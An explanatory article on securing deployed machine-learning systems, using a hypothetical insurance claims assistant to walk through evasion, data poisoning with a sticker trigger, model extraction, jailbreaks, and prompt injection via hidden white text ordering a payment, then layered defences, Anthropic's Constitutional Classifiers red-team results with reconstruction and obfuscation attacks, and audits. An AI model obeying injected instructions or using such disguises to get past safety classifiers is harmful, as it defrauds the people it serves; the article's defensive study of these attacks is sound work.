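# Layered security for deployed machine-learning systems: audits, attack scenarios and patching

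## What a deployed machine-learning system consists of and how it is attacked

A deployed machine-learning system is a trained model in use, together with its data, the software that serves it, the application code around it, and the tools and permissions it can use. Attackers can target any of these parts, and some, such as the training data, have no close counterpart in older software. Layered security protects the system with several safeguards, so that one may stop, limit or reveal an attack that another has missed. Organisations check these safeguards with audits and simulated attacks, and fix the problems they find.

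### The claims assistant and its parts

In a hypothetical example, an insurer runs a claims assistant, a language model on its own servers that reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up policies and can issue small payments. A separate image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, checks photographs of damage for signs of fraud.

Suppose a policyholder emails the insurer a garage's repair estimate and three photographs of a dented door. The application code, ordinary software that the insurer's developers wrote, splits the email into its parts and passes the photographs to the classifier, which returns a fraud score. The code then searches the retrieval store, an indexed collection of policy documents and earlier correspondence, for passages relevant to the claim. It combines those passages with the email, the text of the estimate and the insurer's standing instructions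 into one prompt, which it sends to the inference server. This program loads the model weights, the numbers that training produced, and computes the reply.

The reply may contain a request to use a tool, such as the policy database or the payment service. The application code carries out the request using the assistant's credentials (the passwords and keys that those services accept) and records it in the logs. The system also depends on its training data. The insurer tuned the language model on old claims letters and trained the classifier on photographs that its staff had labelled genuine or fraudulent.

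Security engineers usually group an owner's aims under confidentiality (only authorised people can read information), integrity (only authorised people can change it) and availability (the service stays up). In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) add several more, including "agency control", meaning that a model must not exceed its user's intent or its own permissions when it acts. They point out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The claims assistant counts as an agent because it can pay out money.

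### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a working model to get a wrong prediction. A claimant could edit a photograph of faked damage, changing the pixels too slightly for a claims handler to notice, until the classifier scores it as genuine. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software, describes the attack as a search for a barely perceptible change δ to an input *x* that makes a model *f* produce a desired outcome *o*, so that *f*(*x* + δ) = *o*. The search is easier with more access to the model. Someone who holds the weights can use the model's gradients to work out which way to shift each pixel. Someone who sees only exact fraud scores can still keep every edit that improves the score. An attacker who gets only a few tries, and sees only "accepted" or "referred" each time, learns little. The chapter gives a cautious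 assessment of how much these attacks matter in practice: spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters, but nearly all the sophisticated examples come from academics showing that an attack is feasible.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker manipulates the training data to change how the model handles later inputs. A dishonest garage could submit dozens of legitimate claims whose photographs all show the same small sticker. Once the insurer retrains the classifier on them, it may associate the sticker with honest claims, and the garage can then add the sticker to fraudulent ones. Poisoning can also be crude. *Security and Privacy* reports that an antivirus company alleged in 2015 that a competitor had uploaded harmless files, labelled as viruses, to its virus-collection portal so that its product would raise false alarms. An attacker can also mislead the assistant without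 any retraining by planting a forged policy document in the retrieval store.

Model extraction requires only the ability to query the model. The attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs. A fraud ring holding many policies could copy the insurer's classifier this way by noting which photographs led to a payment and which went to a human investigator. It could then test its evasion attacks on the copy. Commercial rivals may instead use extraction to build their own models. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning operations, reports an allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek derived its V3 model from unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models.

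Attackers can extract private data from models because models tend to memorise parts of their training data. An attacker who knows a claimant's name might give the assistant the opening of an injury report and see whether it continues with details from the real file. A narrower attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can be damaging if the data came from people with a particular illness. *Security and Privacy* reported no known malicious use of membership inference outside the laboratory when it went to press. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that private data can also leak from the retrieval store, the prompt or the logs, and that fixing one source does not fix the others. For example, training that prevents memorisation does not stop the search function from returning another customer's letters.

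A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. The attacker changes only the prompt, often by framing the request as role-play or spreading it over several messages. For example, a claimant might send friendly emails over a week to get the assistant to draft a doctor's letter about an injury that never occurred. This could happen even though the developer trained the model to refuse and the insurer runs a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs.

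Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads, to divert the model from its user's task. For example, a garage could put white text on the white background of its estimate, and an honest policyholder could forward the estimate without noticing the text. If the model follows the hidden text, the garage gains whatever the assistant's tools allow, such as a payment or another customer's details. The weakness arises because instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of text. SQL injection is a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, but *Security and Privacy* warns that the cleaning techniques that work there fail on prompts, which are far more malleable. The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is not quite settled. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt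 injection, and the two can overlap in the claims assistant, because an email is both a customer's message and outside content.

The assistant also faces the attacks that any server faces. An intruder who exploits a bug in the serving software can take the weights, credentials and logs without going through the model. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes one such bug, CVE-2025-53002, in LLaMA-Factory, a toolkit for fine-tuning language models. The toolkit let users specify the path to an adapter, a small file of additional weights, and opened the file with a function that rebuilds stored objects and can run code hidden among them. A crafted adapter could therefore give an attacker control of the machine. If the insurer's engineers left such a toolkit open to the whole office network, an attacker could reach it from one compromised laptop. Careless set-up does similar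 damage without any bug. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites the ShadowRay incident, in which weak authentication let attackers seize computing resources and take data. It also cites a single misconfiguration at the face-recognition company Clearview AI that exposed credentials and, through them, the company's code.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and threat models

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adopts a broad definition of a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. By this definition, the assistant has a vulnerability if it makes a payment because of hidden text, even though every line of its code does what the programmer intended. An exploit is the input, program or series of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a software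 change that removes one. Mitigations, such as filtering traffic or isolating a server from the rest of the network, reduce the harm but leave the vulnerable code in place. Security staff call them compensating controls when they stand in for a missing fix.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, usually in a named software product. MITRE, a non-profit organisation in the United States, leads the scheme and had delegated the right to assign identifiers to about 120 bodies by 2020. The first identifiers date from 1999, and by August 2020 the list held about 140,000. Spring and colleagues explain that CVEs matter because scanning products check software versions against the list. American government rules also demand patches for all "known" vulnerabilities, which readers generally take to mean those with a CVE.

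That habit leaves a gap in how flaws in models are recorded. A memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, gets a CVE like any other bug. A weakness in the learning method itself is more abstract, and the CVE scheme has seldom had to handle flaws of that kind. Spring and colleagues date the last such case in traditional computing to about 2008, when practical attacks appeared on MD5, a standard algorithm for fingerprinting files. Model weaknesses have been handled inconsistently. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) compares two findings from 2019. A flaw that let outsiders build a copy of a model in a product of the security company Proofpoint received a CVE, but a way past Cylance's malware detector received only an advisory note from CERT, a coordination centre for vulnerability reports. An insurer that monitors only the CVE list will therefore learn about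 flaws in its inference server but may miss those in its classifier.

The threat model determines which attacks deserve attention. It describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. For the claims assistant, one entry might describe a claimant who wants money, can send emails and photographs, sees the replies and knows nothing about the weights. Other entries would cover the garage whose documents arrive through honest customers and an administrator who can read the logs. *Security and Privacy* sets out the usual procedure. Analysts establish the attackers' aims and abilities, diagram how data moves through the system, and check every component and connection for threats. They then rank the threats by rough scores for likelihood and damage, and developers use the ranking to decide which defences to build and test.

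In an audit, examiners compare a system and its records with stated criteria and give evidence for each conclusion. In a red-team test, people or programs attack the system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Patch management is the routine by which an organisation learns of vulnerabilities in the software it runs, decides which to fix first, installs the patches and checks that they took effect.

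### Software flaws and model failures

The LLaMA-Factory bug is in the line of code that loads the adapter. An engineer can find that line, reproduce the attack with the same crafted file, change the line and test the file again. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), generally treat a flaw as a part of a program that can cause the system to violate its security requirements. They classify 50 documented cases by how and when each flaw entered the system and where it is located. Mistakes recur in software, but each copy has its own location in the code. For example, *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* reports more than 17 variants of SQL injection in separate database modules of one project, llama_index.

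When the assistant follows a hidden instruction in an estimate, engineers cannot trace the failure to a faulty weight. The same estimate may have no effect on the next run, since language models commonly choose their words partly at random. If one wording stops working, an attacker can try another, switch languages or use a picture of the text. Failures therefore have to be measured as a rate over many inputs and runs, and stopping one phrasing is weak evidence that a defence will stop the next. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reports that small code changes often deal with software vulnerabilities, whereas more than a decade of research on altered images has brought little progress in making classifiers robust.

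Software repair is less tidy than this suggests. Landwehr and colleagues mention flaws that nobody could remove because the system depended on them. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and defended the same programs, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted new source code. In one of those rounds, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds belong to continuing contests, so the figure is not a general failure rate for patches. It does show that a program can still be vulnerable after a flaw has been located and its patch has passed a test. When that happens, software still has a specific piece of code to inspect and correct, while a model does not.

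### From "penetrate and patch" to risk analysis

Security specialists learned to distrust fixing flaws one at a time long before anyone deployed a language model. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described "tiger teams", authorised attackers who tried to break into computers that the US military proposed to trust with secrets. In every test he took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. The best design he met was Honeywell's Multics operating system. Honeywell corrected all the implementation flaws that the team reported, but the team got in again through a hole that the corrections had opened. Schell concluded that new testers tend to find more holes even after earlier testers have found all they could. He also concluded that fixes are likely to have flaws of their own, because the original holes came from the difficulty of the design and not from stupidity.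 He called the result the "penetrate and patch treadmill", in which an attacker needs only one hole that the designer has missed.

His remedy was to rebuild the system around a security kernel, a small body of code that controls all access to information and that evaluators can check against a mathematical model. The Air Force's 1974 evaluation of Multics had called such restructuring essential. Karger and Schell (2002) revisited that evaluation in *Thirty Years Later* and found that products in 2002 generally lacked even the protections Multics had started with. McGraw (1997), in *Testing for security during development*, made a less demanding criticism of commercial software companies, which was that they analysed security only after release and at the level of the network. He proposed examining security-critical code during development, with methods borrowed from software safety.

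McGraw later applied the argument to machine learning. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, written for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) complained that the field was repeating the early years of software security, with one publicised exploit after another and little engineering in between. They start instead from a system's design, dividing a generic system into nine components, from raw data in the world through datasets, learning algorithm and model to outputs. They identify 78 risks across these components and the system as a whole. They sort known attacks into six categories: manipulation of the training data, the inputs or the model, and extraction of any of the three. Evading the insurer's photo check is input manipulation. If someone published a base model with a concealed backdoor and the insurer downloaded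 it, that would be model manipulation.

The 78 risks come from reasoning about a design, so the list shows engineers where to look but doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong. It also has gaps that matter for the claims assistant, because McGraw and colleagues mostly leave out attacks on infrastructure and their generic system ends at the model's outputs, with no component for the tools and credentials that turn an output into a payment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, writing six years later, give separate stages to retrieval and memory and to tool use. Design-level analysis also doesn't replace attack testing. Landwehr and colleagues, who were also dissatisfied with penetrate and patch, held that even a system built by better methods needs testing, because flaws that its designers avoided in the specification can return in the code.

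## The layers of a security programme and what they add up to

Suppose the hidden text in the garage's forwarded estimate tells the claims assistant to pay £180 into an account the garage controls. A full security programme has eight layers, each of which gives the insurer a chance to prevent, limit or notice that payment. Some layers act months before the email arrives and exist mainly to stop other attacks. The last two act only after something has gone wrong.

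### The layers in the order an attack meets them

An asset inventory lists every model, dataset, software package, service account and tool in the system, with a version and an owner for each. Supply-chain checks compare what the insurer downloads with what the publisher released, usually by computing a short fingerprint of each file and matching it against the published one. Together they would expose an outdated copy of LLaMA-Factory on a forgotten test machine, or a base model that someone had altered on a download site. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the publisher's, so a backdoor that the publisher missed would pass the check. Poisoned photographs also get through, since they enter the training data as part of real claims. Most of the cost is staff time, because someone has to update the list whenever a team tries a new tool. A machine left off the list is also likely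 to go unpatched.

Network and identity controls determine which people and machines can reach each part of the system. The insurer can place the inference server where only the application code can connect to it, give every service its own narrow credentials, and require a second proof of identity from administrators. An intruder on an office laptop then has no direct route to the weights. None of this stops the garage's estimate, which arrives by email, a channel the insurer has to keep open to strangers. The assistant then requests the payment with valid credentials, so the request looks normal. The controls also slow the insurer's own engineers, who need permission for each new connection and must replace keys regularly.

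Input checks examine the email before the language model reads it. Some are fixed rules in the application code, which can reject unusual file types. The code can also turn each page of the estimate into an image, read the visible words back and compare them with the text stored in the file, which would expose white text on a white background. The garage could evade that rule by printing its instruction in ordinary black type among the terms and conditions. Safeguard classifiers, the other kind of input check, are more likely to catch that version, but they may miss an instruction split across two attachments or written in a language that was rare in their training data. Every check adds delay and blocks some honest customers, such as a claimant who quotes a scam email to report it.

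The text then reaches the model, whose developer has trained it to refuse forbidden requests and to distrust instructions inside documents. This resistance costs the insurer nothing extra per message and stops many crude attempts, but it is much weaker against prepared attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that a model with no other protection refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts. The model would presumably refuse a larger share of harmful requests that didn't use a jailbreak. Training a model to refuse more tends to make it refuse legitimate questions as well.

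Output checks examine what the model produces before anything acts on it. In the claims assistant, they cover both replies to the customer and requests to use a tool. One rule can block a reply that contains a policy number belonging to someone other than the sender. Another can compare the payee's account with the one on the claim file, which would stop the garage's payment. A reply that paraphrases another customer's injury report contains no number to match, so only a classifier could catch it, and an attacker can ask the model to write in a code that the classifier doesn't recognise. Checking complete replies makes customers wait longer, but if the insurer checks replies piece by piece, some text may be sent before a problem is detected.

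Limits on tools and payments work differently, because the code that enforces them never interprets the text. The payment service could refuse any single payment above £200, stop after £2,000 in a day and pay only accounts that a member of staff has verified. The assistant's database credentials could open only the policy of the customer whose email it is handling. These limits hold even if the attacker fully controls the model's output. But they don't detect fraud, so a garage with a verified account can still fraudulently collect £180 at a time, costing the insurer up to £2,000 a day until someone notices. Tighter limits send more claims to staff, which delays honest customers and reduces the savings that justified the assistant. Staff who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them carefully.

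Monitoring collects logs from all the other layers and raises alerts. It can connect events that looked harmless separately, such as 15 payments of £180 for cars that one garage repaired. It cannot detect anything that the logs leave out, and its alerts often come after the money has gone. Alerts are also hard to use when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 daily emails are attacks, and an alarm catches nine of them but also goes off for 1% of the others, analysts receive about 109 alerts a day, of which nine are real. The insurer pays for storage as well as the analysts' time, and it must protect the bank details and medical information in the logs.

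Incident response begins when someone decides that an alert is real. The insurer would switch off the payment tool, cancel the assistant's credentials, preserve the prompts and logs, work out which customers the attack affected, and restore the service after closing the route the attacker used. None of this recovers money that the garage has already withdrawn. The main burdens are downtime and rehearsals, and a plan that staff haven't rehearsed may fail in a real incident.

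Guidance for incidents of this kind is still in preparation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's standard incident-response guide, SP 800-61, as future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react. The insurer could prepare for this with a simple rule that automatically suspends the payment tool after an unusual number of payments in an hour.

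### How NIST's Cyber AI Profile arranges the measures

NIST also publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts security measures under six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply the Framework to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft that NIST released as IR 8596 on 16 December 2025. The draft has one table for each Function, covering the Framework's Subcategories, which are the specific results an organisation should aim for. It adds considerations about AI and proposed priorities for each Subcategory, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

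The draft also divides the subject into three Focus Areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the examples for this area include customer-service organisations, so the claims assistant belongs here. "Defend" covers using AI in an organisation's own security work, and would apply if the insurer's analysts had a model sort their 109 daily alerts. "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, such as a claimant who generates a picture of a dented door.

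Most of the eight layers fit clearly under the six Functions. The asset inventory belongs to Identify, while version 2.0 of the Framework puts supply-chain risk under Govern. Network and identity controls, input and output checks, the model's trained resistance and the payment limits all serve Protect. Monitoring is the core of Detect, and incident response covers Respond and Recover. Govern also includes decisions that no technical layer can make, such as who sets the £200 limit and who may switch the assistant off. According to Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), the Govern part of the draft recommends, for example, that the relevant teams understand which business results depend on AI and can respond when an AI system makes errors.

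The Framework groups measures by purpose, so an organisation could have measures under every Function and still have only one layer in the path of the garage's email. Counting completed Subcategories would not show this. The insurer would have to trace each attacker in its threat model through the system and note which measures that attacker meets.

Comments on the December 2025 draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release an initial public draft during the year. It held a workshop in January and three online working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records requests for consistent terms, worked use cases and a Profile that stays stable. By November 2026 NIST had renamed the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page listed no newer draft and gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".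 The insurer can use the tables as a checklist in the meantime, though the priorities in them may change. Mondaq suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the non-binding Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security.

### The arithmetic of combined layers

The share of attacks that gets through a whole programme depends on how often each layer fails and on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Take three layers that each miss 10% of attacks. Their misses are independent if an attack that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other attack to pass the next. In that case, the share that evades all three is:

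0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks evade all three layers for some common reason. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss another 5 percentage points from the remaining 95%, a rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. If these other misses are independent, the total is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

Fifty times as many attacks now get through. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the increase, because each would still stop 90% of attacks.

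The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed) × P(third misses, given that both missed)

If the layers miss attacks independently, each factor is 0.10. In the second case, the factors are about 0.10, 0.53 and 0.95, so the third layer stops only about one in 20 of the attacks that reach it, although it performs as well as the first when tested alone. To find these factors, the insurer has to test each layer on the attacks that got past the earlier ones.

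The same calculation helps in deciding which layer to add. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would leave the total at about 5%, however well it handled everything else. Even a layer that missed half of all attacks would cut the total to 2.5% if its misses were unrelated to those of the other layers. False alarms also add up. If each of three checks wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest emails, together they block up to 1.5%, so an extra layer can turn away customers while stopping hardly any additional attacks.

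All these percentages are calculated as if attacks were drawn at random from a fixed collection, but attackers choose what to send. If a fraud ring tries 20 unrelated approaches, each with a 0.1% chance of passing every layer, it has about a 2% chance of at least one success. If each approach has a 5% chance, that rises to about 64%. Once an approach works, the ring can repeat it, and nearly everything it sends will then belong to the 5% that passes every layer. Beating one layer gains the ring nothing if the next layer catches the same email, so an attacker who adapts to the defence will look for weaknesses that the layers share.

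The claims assistant could easily have such weaknesses. If its input classifier, language model and output classifier share a base model or similar training examples, one unusual language or disguise could defeat all three. Access rights can create a shared weakness too. If one administrator's account can edit the input rules, raise the payment limit and delete the logs, anyone who steals its password can defeat three layers. The payment limit recognises no attacks, but it can add a lot of protection because it doesn't share the classifiers' weakness to disguised text.

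### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published measurements of a defence that combines input checks, trained resistance and output checks. The defence is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

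The first version places one classifier before the model and another after it. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that describes permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and restricted content, such as ways of acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and use a model to invent further attacks. They then fine-tune language models on the examples, along with harmless text that teaches the classifiers what to allow. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

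After the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. In training, the researchers compare each estimate with the label of the complete text, which encourages the classifier to flag harmful replies early.

The main results come from two different builds. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions using a single jailbreak strategy. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, the best participant got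 six. Participants did extract some harmful information, and the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

The second build used improved classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests on jailbreaks kept out of the training data, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real user traffic and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The thousands of hours of human attacks took place before this build, so they don't directly show how well it would withstand determined attackers.

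One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak in the prototype. The cause was a bug in the serving software, which passed on up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. The classifier had worked correctly, but the bug had partly disabled that layer of security.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by attacking the older design again, and found it vulnerable to two kinds of attack. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble it. Obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing chemical names with food flavourings. If an attacker combines the two, the input classifier receives only fragments and the output classifier receives only a disguised reply,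 so both fail on the same attack.

Disguising an attack makes the model less useful to the attacker, because a model reasons less well when it has to write in code. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found the gap between the two attacks worrying, since it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that reduce the model's performance even less.

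Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, so they looked for ways to reduce this. In an intermediate version, a small classifier screened every conversation and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

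The probe is hard to train because each label describes a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation can begin with many innocent sentences. The training method gives the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score an innocent opening as harmless without much penalty. It also averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens, which stops one odd word from setting off the alarm. In the live system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores (*z*) as follows:

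*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own rebuild of the older pair. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
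|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The paper reports that the final system uses 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, and it uses about 29 times less than the older pair. The refusal rate is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%, but their own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture can explain little of the improvement. At 0.05%, an insurer with 20,000 emails a day would have about ten blocked.

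The final system may well be more robust, but the vulnerability counts are too small to establish this firmly. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, took 30 hours to find its single high-risk vulnerability, and never got adequate answers to all eight questions. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, one or none would still turn up by chance about 12% of the time at that rate.

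The result also depends on who is attacking. In the two-stage version, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got every question answered at the required level of detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the layers' failures overlap. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, they compared how the probe and two separate classifiers ranked the attacks. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The arithmetic predicts this gain for layers that miss different attacks. However, the researchers chose the weights for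 each combination on the same data that they used to score it, although equal weights did almost as well. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody had tried to find inputs that fool the probe and the classifier together.

The insurer could build something similar, because it runs its own language model and can read the internal numbers that a probe uses, which a company renting a model over the internet usually can't do. The insurer would have to write its own constitution and run its own tests, since both papers deal with weapons questions and neither measures prompt injection or fraudulent payments. It would also need a stricter definition of failure, because the garage could profit from two payments in eight attempts, while a jailbreak that answers two of eight weapons questions is far from universal.

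### Landseer and defences that interfere

Anthropic's engineers trained their layers to work together, whereas an organisation that takes defences from separate research papers may find that one undoes another. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a framework at Purdue University that combines published defences and measures the results. They call two defences structurally composable if one can take the other's output and the combined pipeline runs. Qualitative composability is harder to achieve because it requires that neither defence significantly harm the other or the model's accuracy.

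The first of Landseer's three steps brings a defence into the framework. Users rerun the original code, check that the result falls within 3% of the published one, record what the code needs and produces, and package it so that it runs independently of other software. The second step generates the valid combinations of defences, which can be applied before, during or after training, or in the deployed system. Many combinations begin with the same operations, so the framework stores and reuses the results of those operations. The study covered about 700 combinations.

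In the third step, Landseer looks for interference by comparing each combination with the same combination minus one defence. Suppose a model with defences A, B and C scores worse on some measure than a model with only B and C. B may have nothing to do with the drop, so Landseer checks whether adding A to C alone causes the same drop, and traces the problem to the smallest combination that shows it. In the experiments, changes below 2% counted as negligible and changes above 5% as severe.

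The researchers examined 15 pairs of defences that earlier work had discussed, and found conflicts in eight. Five of the eight involve adversarial training, which protects a classifier against altered images by including such images in its training. It conflicted with each of these defences:

- watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let an owner recognise a stolen copy of the model
- fingerprinting, which identifies a stolen copy from the model's natural behaviour
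- the removal of backdoors after training
- differential privacy in the deployed system, which adds random noise to protect individual records
- a method of explaining the classifier's decisions

The other three conflicts were between watermarks and backdoor removal, between differential privacy during training and fingerprinting, and between differential privacy during training and a post-training defence against altered images.

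The watermark in these tests is itself a backdoor planted by the owner, a small patch on some training images that the model learns to associate with a chosen answer. This plausibly explains why watermarks clash with backdoor removal, since the defence cannot distinguish the owner's backdoor from an attacker's.

Whether two defences conflict can depend on when engineers apply them. Adversarial training conflicted with backdoor removal after training, but both defences improved when engineers filtered suspicious images out of the data before training. Protection against altered images also improved when engineers applied one defence during training and another afterwards. Order sometimes matters within a single stage too. Filtering the data before adding the watermark generally gave better results than the reverse, but only when the pipeline also contained a later defence, such as adversarial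 training.

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. Since they also count improvements as interference, the figure doesn't mean that 95% of combinations are harmful.

The insurer's engineers might want to filter out the garage's stickered photographs, train the photo classifier to resist edited images and add a watermark in case someone copies it. Landseer's results suggest filtering first, then measuring all three protections again after each addition. The evidence is narrow, however, because every test used one small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, and none involved a language model. The researchers also assume that combining defences creates no new kinds of attack, and they did not vary the defences' settings, though different settings might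 remove some of the conflicts or create others.

Many of the defences were never tested in combination. By the researchers' count, 11 of the 35 they surveyed had no public code, four more were set aside because they were designed for tabular data, and another six failed because of errors the researchers could not fix. They built 11 of the 14 remaining usable defences into the framework. These numbers are approximate because they don't quite match the researchers' notes on individual defences.

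Defensive distillation, an early and well-known defence against altered images, was among those without public code. The code for a method of tracing whether someone had trained on a given dataset had faults that the team could not fix. IBM's library for differential privacy ran, but the resulting classifiers reached less than 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one type of network and about 35% with another. Some defences worked as published but could not be combined with the rest, such as the widely used adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, which relied on a software framework incompatible with the other tools. The team used a different method instead. An insurer that wants to add a defence from a research paper should therefore allow time to get the code running and repeat the original experiment before testing the defence alongside its existing layers.

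## Security audits: what is examined and what an audit can show

The eight layers protect the insurer only if its staff have built them, switched them on and kept them running. An auditor checks whether they have, and also looks at things attackers may never touch, such as an unused account or a missing training record.

### From scope to follow-up

An audit starts with its scope, which for the insurer might be only the inference server and the application code, or might also include the payment service, the photo classifier and the training data. The auditor usually works from the asset inventory, which may be incomplete. Joe Brinkley of Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system), makes this point in Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026). Inventory tools look for servers and network addresses, so they miss "shadow AI", the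 tools that employees use without approval. If a claims handler pastes injury reports into an unapproved chatbot, the traffic looks like ordinary web browsing. Cobalt attributes 44% of confirmed AI security incidents to shadow AI.

The audit criteria may come from a law, a contract, the insurer's own rules or a published framework such as NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile. A criterion such as "access to the model is appropriately restricted" leaves nearly everything to the auditor's judgement. If the criterion is "only the application code's service account can connect to the inference server", the auditor can test it in an afternoon.

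The auditor then collects evidence. Each record needs something independent to set beside it, because the insurer's staff wrote most of the records themselves.

| What the auditor asks for | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|
| Inventory of components and models, with versions and owners | The software and model files actually on the servers |
| Access lists for staff and service accounts | The current staff list and the tasks each account performs |
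| Training-data records, with the source and labeller of each batch | A sample of photographs and letters from the training set |
| Patch records | The dates the fixes came out and the versions now running |
| Reports of past attack tests | Proof that someone fixed each weakness and tested it again |
| Alert logs | Analysts' notes on what they did about each alert |

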